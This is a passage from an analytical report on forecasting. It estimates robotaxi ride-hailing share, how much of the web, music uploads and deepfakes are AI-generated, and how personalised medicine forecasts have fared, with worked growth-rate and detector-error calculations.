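California also counts every contact, however slight. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 per million in the second. The rate is useful for tracking Waymo over time but is a poor basis for comparison with human drivers, who seldom report scraping a kerb.

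### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo served five US cities at the end of 2025. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown that lists 14 metropolitan regions and at least 3,800 cars on 1 September 2026, including more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

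Waymo's promises about cities have been much more reliable than those in Brooks's table. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. It named Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and all five were on the September list along with four others. A company's own record is therefore a better reference class for its next target than the whole industry's.

The number of rides has grown less steadily than the number of cities. Waymo provided a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But Hubbard shows that the third-quarter total of 4.08 million rides was 3% below the second quarter's. Ridership was weak in July and August, when Waymo was only beginning to return to freeways after a pause of more than two months. September's weekly rate was just 8% above April's.

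Meanwhile the cars drove 18% further than in the previous quarter, and 47.9% of their miles were without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including preparation for new areas and a fleet that has grown faster than demand. Fleet growth outpacing demand would count against forecasts that rides will rise in step with the number of cars.

Tesla is a long way behind Waymo. The Daily Upside puts Tesla's fleet at a few hundred cars, against about 4,000 for Waymo. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said it would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he had lowered this to doubling a fleet of about 30. Tesla also hoped to open in six more cities in 2025 and opened in none of them. In January 2026 it removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin cars.

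Tesla's planned Cybercab has no steering wheel. US rules require special approval for cars that do not meet the federal standards for such equipment, and as of April 2026 they limited these cars to 2,500 a year. Amazon's Zoox already uses cars without a steering wheel, and at the start of 2026 it was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Chinese operators such as Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide together have more cars than the American ones. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs resets China robotaxi fleet stock forecast* reports a forecast that China's fleet would grow from 5,000 in 2025 to 14,000 by the end of 2026. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Goldman Sachs expects 705,000 in 2030, or 12% of China's shared cars. The fleet would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year for four years to reach that number. None of these cars count towards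 LEAP's question, which covers only the United States.

Some forecasts may now be too cautious. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expected large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Waymo is already in 14 US regions, and Pony AI planned to be in more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, although many of these fleets are still small.

### The panel's forecasts and the superforecaster's method

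The median expert in LEAP's survey forecast that robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing trips would be 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The main evidence for the actual share will be the financial reports of companies with at least 1% of the ride-hailing market or 5% of the autonomous ride-hailing market.

The share has to triple every year to go from 0.27% in late 2024 to 7.3% in 2027, but then has to grow by only 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030. An S-curve through all three points levels off at about 21%, so growth would be almost over by 2030. Few of the experts can have believed that. More likely, many of them chose a plausible figure for each year without checking the growth rates they implied.

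Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he first checked whether the starting figure, 0.27%, measured the same thing as the eventual answer would. It covered only Waymo, which reports its rides fairly openly, so he had to consider whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would be as open. He assumed the figure would double each year, based on a Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's own data, which gives his 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

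He suspects the experts expected progress in AI to quickly increase the number of robotaxis. He compares capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with one city and one set of rules at a time. He still expects robotaxis to take nearly the whole market eventually.

Mayland's checks missed an error in the starting figure. Murphy and colleagues labelled the figure "Q4 2024", but calculated it by dividing the 250,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in April 2025 by an estimate of all ride-hailing trips in 2024. The count of robotaxi rides was therefore about five months newer than its label. Annual doubling means growth by a factor of 1.33 in five months, so correcting the date reduces 17.3% to about 13%.

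### Two S-curves that barely differ before 2028

A logistic curve adds a ceiling to Mayland's doubling, and it is easy to calculate by hand in this form:

y/(L − y) = [y₀/(L − y₀)] × gᵗ.

Here y₀ is the starting share, L is the ceiling, t is the number of years and g is the factor by which the share grows each year while it is small. The table starts from 0.27% in 2024, with g = 2.

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
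|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 2027 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2028 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 2029 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 2030 | 9.3% | 14.8% |

The gap in 2027 is about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knows the total number of ride-hailing trips well enough to detect it. If the true total were 10% higher than the estimate, a measured share of 2.1% would really be 1.9%.

### The share in 2026

The California rides and the size of Waymo's fleet allow a rough estimate of the current national share. California has about 2,150 of Waymo's cars, counting a few dozen in San Diego. Together they give 51,000 rides a day, or about 24 per car. The other 1,650 or so cars are mostly in newer markets. If each of those gives 15 to 24 rides a day, Waymo's national total is 76,000 to 90,000 rides a day, or about 530,000 to 630,000 a week.

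Herger estimated a much higher total, about 4 million rides a month, by scaling up from 1.4 million in the San Francisco area. But California's figures show an average of 1.36 million a month in the third quarter for the whole state, including Los Angeles. He or his source seems to have mistaken a state total for a local one.

Taking 83,000 rides a day as a central estimate, the share in September 2026 was

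83,000 / 13,600,000 ≈ 0.6%.

If the ride-hailing market has grown by 10% a year since 2024, the share is 0.5%. Tesla's few hundred cars would add a few hundredths of a percentage point at most, and many of their rides had a safety monitor on board.

The share is therefore a little over half of what both S-curves give for 2026. Part of the shortfall comes from the misdated starting figure. Since April 2025, Waymo's rides have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year, not far below doubling. Waymo aims for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but at a growth factor of 1.8 a year it would reach that number around August 2027.

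The 7.3% that the experts forecast for 2027 now looks unreachable, since it would require a twelvefold increase in about a year. Mayland's forecast of 2.2% would require nearly a fourfold increase.

### Goldman Sachs's two forecasts

In June 2025, Goldman Sachs expected robotaxis to earn $7 billion in 2030, or about 8% of the US ride-hailing market (Fortune, 2025). It based this on a fleet of about 35,000 cars, up from 1,500. If robotaxis' share of trips matched their share of revenue, each car would have to give about 31 rides a day. At California's present rate of 24 rides per car per day, the same fleet would provide about 6% of trips.

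Ten months later the bank had almost tripled its forecast. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts US revenue at $19 billion in 2030. The earlier figures imply a total market of about $88 billion, so $19 billion would be 22% of it. The share would be somewhat lower if cheap robotaxis attract people who would not otherwise take a ride. Chang and colleagues expect many such rides. In their main scenario, robotaxis take only 5% of existing ride-hailing bookings in the United States and Canada. Counting the rest of the $19 billion as new business gives a share of about 19%.

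The new forecast is therefore close to the experts' 20%, but there are reasons to discount it. Chang and colleagues describe how Waymo could reach bookings of just over $8 billion in 2030, so more than half of the $19 billion would have to come from companies whose fleets are tiny today. The bank also states that it does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. Both versions of the forecast should also have a wide range around them, because the forecast changed so much in ten months.

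### A forecast for 2030

Starting from 0.6% and allowing four years, the published forecasts require these rates of growth:

| Forecast for 2030 | Share | Growth factor needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | 20% | 2.4 |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 (implied) | 19–22% | 2.4–2.5 |
| Mayland | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2025, and LEAP's superforecasters | 8% | 1.9 |
| California's growth to September 2026, continued | 3% | 1.5 |

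The recent national growth factor of about 1.8 is a sensible median. California's 1.5 is a reasonable 25th percentile, because the state is Waymo's largest market and may show what happens as a market matures. A 75th percentile of 2.1 allows for faster growth as services open in new cities and Tesla or Zoox expands. With a ceiling of 50%, growth factors of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 give 2030 shares of about 3%, 6% and 10%.

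The median depends far more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 20% to 100% only raises the median from 4.9% to 6.0%. A 6% share also looks plausible on a simple check of production, since it would need about 34,000 cars giving 24 rides a day each. A 20% share would need about 113,000 cars, or 28 times Waymo's present fleet.

If the logarithm of the growth factor follows a normal distribution with roughly these quartiles, the chance of reaching 8% is about one in three and the chance of reaching 20% is about 5%. The 5% figure is probably too low because the distribution puts little weight on the possibility, raised in Mayland's pre-mortem, that Tesla turns many existing cars into robotaxis through a software update. A 10% chance seems more reasonable.

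The same data help in estimating whether companies will provide 20 million driverless trips in California in the last quarter of 2030. Reaching that number from the third quarter's 4.08 million would require growth of about 45% a year. Rides grew slightly faster than this in the year to September, but from April to September they grew at an annual rate of only about 20%. A probability of around 40% fits this mixed record.

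The most useful observation in 2027 will be robotaxis' share of rides in San Francisco, because the national share will not show whether the national ceiling is low or high. Waymo had reached 30% in San Francisco by early 2026, 20 months after its full launch there, according to data from the research firm Yipit that Chang and colleagues cite. The national ceiling is the share that robotaxis reach in the places they serve, multiplied by those places' share of all US rides. A ceiling of 20% could mean 40% of rides in places that account for half of all US rides.

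If San Francisco's share stays between 30% and 40% throughout 2027 while many cars drive around empty, a low ceiling becomes more likely. If the share passes 60%, a national ceiling of 20% would be plausible only if the areas robotaxis serve never account for more than a third of US rides. A forecaster should also check waiting times and fares, because a share can stall when a company sends its new cars to other cities.

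## Synthetic media: forecasts, outcomes and what can be counted

Forecasts about synthetic media often mix predictions about how realistic generated text, images, sound and video will be, how much will be produced, and what effect it will have. Each prediction needs separate evidence and should be scored separately, because realism, volume and effect don't always go together. A generated song may fool every listener in a test and have no audience outside it, while a crude fake could start a scandal if enough people want to believe it.

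### How realistic synthetic media has become

According to Scientific American, AI-made fake videos became widely known in late 2017 through face-swapped pornography from a Reddit account called Deepfakes. People in the early videos did not blink realistically, and by early 2018 researchers had developed a detection method based on that flaw. Image generators that make plausible photographs from written descriptions reached the public in 2022, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought fluent generated text to a mass audience that November. In January 2024, somebody called voters before the New Hampshire primary using a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated video with matching speech and sound effects.

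The usual evidence for music is a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in November 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. Only 3% passed, whereas 12.5% would be expected to label all three songs correctly by tossing a coin for each. Either the AI songs sounded more human than the human one, or the pollsters counted "don't know" as a failure. The result suggests that most listeners cannot reliably spot an AI song, but the 97% figure is a poor measure of how realistic the songs are.

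A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it has become to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of fiction. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

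Software can still detect much of what people cannot. Deezer's detector looks for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave in the audio. Anyone forecasting that AI music will be "indistinguishable" from human music therefore has to specify whether they mean to listeners, to software or to both.

### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

Most estimates of the quantity of synthetic media depend on such detectors, which make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of human work that a detector wrongly flags as AI. Its sensitivity is the share of AI work that it correctly flags. The share of items it flags is therefore

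observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share),

and rearranging this gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The table uses a sensitivity of 95%.

| Observed share | False-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2% | 35.5% |
| 35% | 4% | 34.1% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 4% | 1.1% |

Correcting for detector mistakes barely changes an observed share of 35%, because false positives and missed cases roughly cancel out, but an observed share of 5% may be mostly error. Detector mistakes therefore matter most when an application is new and forecasters are trying to measure its early growth. If a detector flags 1% of pages from before the application existed, the true starting share is about zero, and a later reading of 10% does not mean that use has grown tenfold.

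It is hard to find error rates that apply to the material in question. Visokay and colleagues set an open detector from the company Pangram to flag 1% of the human writing in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of the website templates. To check that these were mistakes, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

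Old pages can't be used to measure sensitivity, the share of AI text that a detector catches, so the researchers used collections of text known to come from AI. The open detector caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text unseen in training, but only 36% of the non-English text. If a detector with 36% sensitivity and almost no false positives flags 6% of pages, the true share is about 17%. A forecaster who relied on the uncorrected 6% would conclude that AI writing had hardly spread beyond English.

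These corrections work for large collections of text and cannot settle who wrote a particular story.

### How much of the web AI has written

Three recent studies counted AI text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers new English-language articles and lists. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) for the Pew Research Center, covers a sample of English pages of any age. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages.

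| Study | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |

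Part of the spread comes from the difference between new pages and all pages. Pages that people wrote in 2015 are still online, so AI's share of the whole web is lower than its share of new writing. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample had a publication date in their code, so the 35% may not hold for recent pages without one.

Graphite, a marketing agency, counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written most of it. It averaged the results of three detectors, each with a false-positive rate below 2% and an average miss rate below 2%. Correcting for those rates changes the AI-generated share from 49.9% to about 49.6%. The agency did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited, so their accuracy on those articles is uncertain.

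AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% for five quarters. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite's previous study used one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. That study produced shares 3.3 percentage points higher on average, so joining the old series to the new one would show a decline that never happened.

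Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages are much harder to reconcile, since both teams used the same archive and the same open detector, one month apart. Correcting Pew's figure for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 73% raises it only to about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have had to miss more than 70% of AI pages at Pew's setting. The two teams chose different thresholds and gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters, while Pew used all the body text. Menus and footers in Pew's text may have diluted the signs of AI, which could explain some of the gap. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, a forecaster should pick one series and stay with it.

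Both studies found that AI text is spreading faster than before. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. This acceleration is puzzling given Graphite's plateau, because if half of new pages were AI-written and the web renewed itself at a steady pace, AI's share of all pages would rise more and more slowly. The acceleration probably comes from pages that are not articles, such as product descriptions, or from people using AI to rewrite old pages.

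Much of this text is on sites that few people are likely to visit. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from websites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, that have few links from well-connected sites. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least connected group contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Yahoo and the Internet Archive. AI text was also much rarer on US government sites (5.8%) than on .com sites (29.5%).

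### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

These counts make it possible to score one of the most repeated forecasts about synthetic media. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that by 2026 "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated", and attributed the estimate to unnamed experts. Later writers made the claim sound more certain or better sourced. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted the sentence accurately under a headline that changed "may be" to "will be". Kahlert (2023), in *Less is more, but it’s already all ‘too much’*, wrote that Europol itself had predicted it. Sevilla (2023), in *Navigating the AI content boom*, attributed it to "a study by Europol", so a reader could reasonably assume that Europol had measured something.

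If the forecast was about web text, it was badly wrong. The broadest count, 24%, is 66 percentage points below the forecast 90%, and even Graphite's count of new articles is 40 points below it. But the forecast was worded so that it could almost never fail, because "as much as" and "may" allow any share up to 90%. Europol also defined synthetic media to include anything that AI has manipulated. Many phones use AI to process every photograph they take, so under a literal reading the share for images could already be very high. Nobody can check the forecast as written, because Europol didn't specify whether "content" means pages, files, hours of video or views.

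### Eight million deepfakes

The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* estimates that eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The eight million figure began as a projection. Colman's *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* attributes it to a government study and says the number "is projected to surge", and IET's *UK government to crack down on deepfakes with world first detection framework* also calls it projected. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes the estimate to "government figures". In a case study, the UK government dropped the word "estimated" and stated that around eight million were shared, while West Midlands News reported "more than eight million".

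The arithmetic also suggests that the 8 million figure was a projection. Growth from 500,000 to 8 million in two years is exactly sixteenfold, which is what someone would get by assuming that the number doubles every six months. The 500,000 was probably a projection too. It matches a figure that DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, gave to Reuters in May 2023 as an estimate of how many video and voice deepfakes people would share on social media during the whole of that year.

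No count exists for 2025, so the forecast of eight million deepfakes can't be checked. It is also unclear whether a video shared by a thousand people is one deepfake or a thousand, and whether a harmless face-swap joke belongs in the total. Different definitions could easily change the total by more than a factor of sixteen. Deezer alone detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, most of which nobody would call deepfakes.

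### Uploads, listening and reach in music

Deezer's own counts are among the most useful in synthetic media, because the company runs the same detector on everything it receives. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to more than 50,000 in November. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) continue the series. Dividing each count by the AI tracks' share of uploads gives total uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks from that total gives the number of other uploads.

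| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so AI music was adding to human music rather than replacing it. In July 2026 Deezer announced that AI music had passed half of uploads, at 90,000 tracks a day, but it passed half only on peak days in June. If about 95,000 other tracks still arrived each day, the average share was 49%. The share also rises more slowly as it gets higher, so doubling the AI tracks to 180,000 a day would raise it to only 65%.

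The daily number of AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer may have stopped growing for now. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still put it at nearly 90,000 in October, although Deezer may have repeated its summer figure. The same announcement gives a total of more than 42 million tracks detected from January 2025 to August 2026, but adding the 13.4 million from 2025 to the daily counts for 2026 gives only about 32 million. The larger total may include tracks that were already on the service when detection began, so a growth rate calculated from it could be misleading.

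Detector error has almost no effect on these shares, if Deezer's stated rates are right. The company says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Correcting for both errors would change 44% to 44.1%. But a detector may do worse on music from a generator it wasn't trained on, so the true number of AI tracks could be higher than Deezer reports. *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* describes a different test in which a detector reached 99.8% accuracy, but says more research is needed into how well such detectors handle altered audio and unfamiliar generators.

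AI music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of the tracks delivered to streaming services. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone manipulates play counts to collect royalties. If 85% still applies, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that entirely AI-made tracks are more than a third of those delivered to Apple Music but receive less than 0.5% of listening.

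AI's share of uploads to Deezer is thus more than a hundred times its share of genuine listening. A forecast about "AI's share of music" could be right on one measure and badly wrong on the other. Listening better measures how far audiences have adopted AI music, but it also depends on company policy. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from search results. If it reversed those policies, listening might rise even if the music and people's tastes stayed the same.

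AI music looks widespread again by a third measure, reach. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

A small share of tracks is enough to produce a large reach. Suppose that each person has 300 saved tracks and that each track has the same independent chance q of being AI-made. The chance of having at least one AI track is

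1 − (1 − q)³⁰⁰,

which reaches 57% when q is only 0.28%. Most people in this group had some AI music, but it could still have been a tiny part of their collections.

### Deepfakes and elections

The effects of deepfakes on elections are even harder to count than songs, but one of the earliest predictions of disruption had unusually clear terms. Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018) quotes Wired's account of a bet that Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, made in June 2018. She would win a Manhattan cocktail if a deepfake disrupted an election campaign anywhere in the world before the end of the year. The video had to receive more than two million views before anyone debunked it.

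No well-known video met those terms. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected that year's US midterms, but it covered only one country. Crootof gave no probability. Assuming both sides staked equally good drinks, the bet made sense for her only if she thought a scandal more likely than not, which would mean a Brier score of at least 0.25. That score would be weak evidence of her skill as a forecaster, because she may not have calculated the odds carefully when only a cocktail was at stake.

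The warnings before the 2024 US election were vaguer. The claim in the title of Hetzner (2024), *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, was compatible with every possible outcome. Hetzner pointed out that 44,000 votes in three states had decided the 2020 election. A narrow margin makes it easier for anything to change the result, but it doesn't show how likely a deepfake is to do so.

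At one point early in the campaign, the play-money prediction market *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* gave a 26% chance of a deepfake that aimed to influence the election, reached at least 100,000 voters, and still convinced many people after a conclusive debunking. The fake Biden call had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, a quarter of the threshold. The forecast would score 0.07 if the answer was "No" and 0.55 if it was "Yes". A judge could have struggled to choose between the two answers because the rules did not say how many believers counted as "many".

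After the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They also argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. If they are right, better and more plentiful deepfakes need not cause more election scandals, because fakes were already plentiful. But their sample contained only cases that journalists had noticed, and it can't be used to determine whether any of those cases changed votes.

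Measuring a deepfake's effect on votes would require an estimate of how people would have voted without it, and a single close election rarely provides one. It is usually better to forecast something that leaves a record, such as whether election officials in a named state will publicly correct a deepfake that at least a million people viewed.

### A forecast question for 2028

The best current subject for a forecast about synthetic media is probably web text, because both the archive and a detector are public. Anyone can repeat the count, so the question doesn't depend on a company continuing to publish its figures:

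> What percentage of 10,000 randomly sampled English-language pages from the last Common Crawl snapshot of 2028 will Pangram's open detector, editlens_Llama-3.2-3B, score at 0.2 or higher? The test must use the version of the detector available on 31 December 2026 and the text-extraction method that Pew Research Center used in August 2026. If Pew has not published such a figure by 30 June 2029, a named researcher who made no forecast will run the test. If the detector or the archive is no longer available, the question is cancelled.

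The question uses the detector's uncorrected result, which avoids an argument in 2029 about error rates. The starting value is the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found in July 2026. Their longest series is for .com pages, where the share averaged 3.8% in the first half of 2024, 5.5% in the same period of 2025 and 9.4% in that of 2026, increases of 1.7 and 3.9 percentage points. The final snapshot of 2028 will come about 2.4 years after the starting value.

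| Assumption | Result in late 2028 |
|---|---|
| Growth returns to 1.7 points a year | 14% |
| Growth continues at 3.9 points a year | 19% |
| Growth doubles to 7.8 points a year | 29% |
| The share keeps multiplying by 1.7 each year | 36% |

The last result is unlikely. It would put AI's share of all pages slightly above the 35% that Pew found among recent dated pages, and the web still contains many old pages that people wrote. For it to happen, AI's share of new pages would have to rise well above its present level.

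The detector will also be more than two years older by then, and may miss more of the text from newer models. If its sensitivity falls by a tenth, a reading of 19% becomes about 17%, which is a reasonable median. A 25th percentile of 14% allows for slower growth or a larger loss of sensitivity, and a 75th percentile of 24% allows for some further acceleration. The chance of a result above 35% is perhaps 5%. To track the detector's sensitivity, a forecaster can generate a few hundred web pages with each major new model and check how many it flags.

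## Personalised medicine: forecasts, outcomes and the time trials take

Personalised medicine covers several kinds of treatment that reach patients by different routes, so it has no single timeline. Four parts are worth forecasting separately.

| Part | Example | What mostly sets the pace | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guided by a patient's genes | A test that matches a cancer drug to a tumour's mutations | How well genes predict disease or response to a drug | Share of eligible patients tested |
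| Therapies made for one patient | A vaccine against the mutations in one person's tumour | Trials, then the time and cost of making each treatment | Patients treated |
| AI advice on diagnosis and treatment | Software that reads scans or writes prescriptions | Permission and doctors' working habits | Decisions made with and without a doctor |
| AI-designed drugs | A psoriasis pill whose molecule a computer helped to choose | Clinical trials | Regulatory approvals |

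People often count AI-designed drugs as personalised medicine because designing them uses much of the same genetic data, but the drugs need not be tailored to individual patients. Listing them in a separate row keeps a successful mass-market pill from being counted as progress in tailoring treatment.

The field has also changed its name. Meyer (2011), in *Welcome to the Journal of Personalized Medicine*, introduced a journal under the older name and pointed out that doctors had always chosen drugs by how likely each was to help the patient. That year, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended "precision medicine" instead, partly because "personalised" suggested a drug made for one person. President Obama launched a Precision Medicine Initiative in 2015, and many researchers adopted the new term.

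Anyone who counts papers or grants under one name may therefore mistake a change of label for a change in activity. Suppose that 1,000 papers a year use "personalised" and 100 use "precision", and a few years later 600 use the first and 900 the second. Papers using "personalised" have fallen by 40%, but the total has risen by 36%. Searching for both terms can still miss some work. Moderna and Merck, for example, used to call their melanoma treatment a personalised cancer vaccine and now call it an individualised neoantigen therapy.

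### Genetic medicine by 2010

Francis Collins led the US government's part of the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA. In 2000, when scientists announced a working draft, he made six predictions for 2010. *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), a critical blog post, reviews them.

| Collins's prediction for 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | True, though many of the tests predicted little |
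| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | True, though some, such as diet and exercise, were very old |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Impossible to settle, because "many" and "genetic medicine" have no definition |
| Genetic testing of embryos before implantation is widely available and its limits fiercely debated | Broadly true, though the technique is older than the genome project's results |
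| A US ban on genetic discrimination | True; Congress passed one in 2008 |
| Access to genetic medicine remains inequitable | True, and almost certain from the start |

HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* reported that most of the predictions in the 2000 list had come true. Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth wrote in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* that the predictions in Collins's 1999 lecture had not. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different texts.

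In the lecture, Collins imagined a smoker called John who has high cholesterol in 2010. John takes 15 genetic tests, learns which diseases he is at risk of, and receives drugs chosen for his genes that bring his risk of heart disease down to normal. Doctors could not actually do this in 2010. According to the blog post, John's family history had already revealed the danger, since his father died at 48 and there was heart disease on that side of the family.

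The forecast failed at the capability stage. Laboratories could run the tests, but the results seldom predicted common diseases well. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that researchers expected five to ten genes, and perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Common diseases turned out to involve far more genes, most with tiny effects. If 10% of people develop a disease and a gene variant raises the odds by 20%, a carrier's risk is 11.8%, a difference too small for most people to change how they live.

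The falling cost of sequencing would have badly misled anyone forecasting personalised medicine. It fell faster than any other cost in Farmer and Lafond's collection, but cheaper sequencing did not make the genes more informative. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* listed very fast sequencing among the decade's unexpected achievements but called progress on personalised treatment disappointing. Collins himself described the consequences for clinical medicine as "modest".

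Collins and colleagues also predicted that by 2020 every tumour would undergo "precise molecular fingerprinting" and gene-based drugs would be reaching the market for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. Their predictions about cancer came closest to being right. They had singled out an experimental leukaemia drug aimed at one abnormal protein, and the FDA approved it as imatinib in 2001. In 2017 the agency approved a drug for any solid tumour with a certain genetic feature. But hospitals still don't test every tumour, and psychiatrists rarely choose a drug by a patient's genes.

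Another forecast from that time, in the Human Genome Project Information Archive, lists effects that people might expect by 2020, including at least six times as many drugs as in 2000, when there were about 500. If that meant drugs on sale, it required 2,500 new ones in twenty years, or 125 a year. Even in the good years of 2023 and 2024, the FDA approved only 55 and 50.

In 2010 Collins told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years". *Missing heritability, polygenic scores, and gene–environment correlation* quotes another of his forecasts, in which he wrote that he was "almost certain" that complete genome sequencing would become part of newborn screening within a few years. Fifteen years later, large studies were sequencing newborns, but sequencing was not a routine part of screening. If "almost certain" meant 95%, the newborn screening forecast has a Brier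 score of 0.90.

### Therapies made for one patient

Treatments made for a single person now exist. For Moderna and Merck's melanoma therapy, technicians sequence the patient's tumour and software selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise. The companies then make a strand of RNA that prompts the immune system to attack cells carrying those mutations. They tested the therapy in a trial of 157 patients who had had surgery to remove a high-risk melanoma. After about three years, patients who received it with a standard immunotherapy drug had a 49% lower risk of recurrence or death than those who received the drug alone.

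The 95% confidence interval for that reduction ran from about 9% to 71%, so the true benefit could be small or very large. The companies began a trial of about 1,100 patients in 2023 to narrow the range. Every patient gets a different product, so the trial tests a method of making treatments, and a successful result would also apply to patients with mutations that nobody in the trial had.

Gene editing has taken personalisation further, to a treatment that cannot go through an ordinary trial because it is made for one patient. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal liver disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood. A team had designed and made an editing therapy for his mutation in about six months. He could later eat more protein and take less medicine. With one patient and no comparison group, the doctors could not measure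 exactly how much of the improvement came from the edit.

In November 2025, the FDA's leaders set out a route for such cases, the plausible mechanism pathway, and the agency published draft guidance in early 2026. The developer has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, aim the therapy at it, know how the disease usually progresses without treatment, confirm that the edit worked, and show that the patient improved. After succeeding in several consecutive patients with different tailor-made therapies, the developer can move towards permission to market them.

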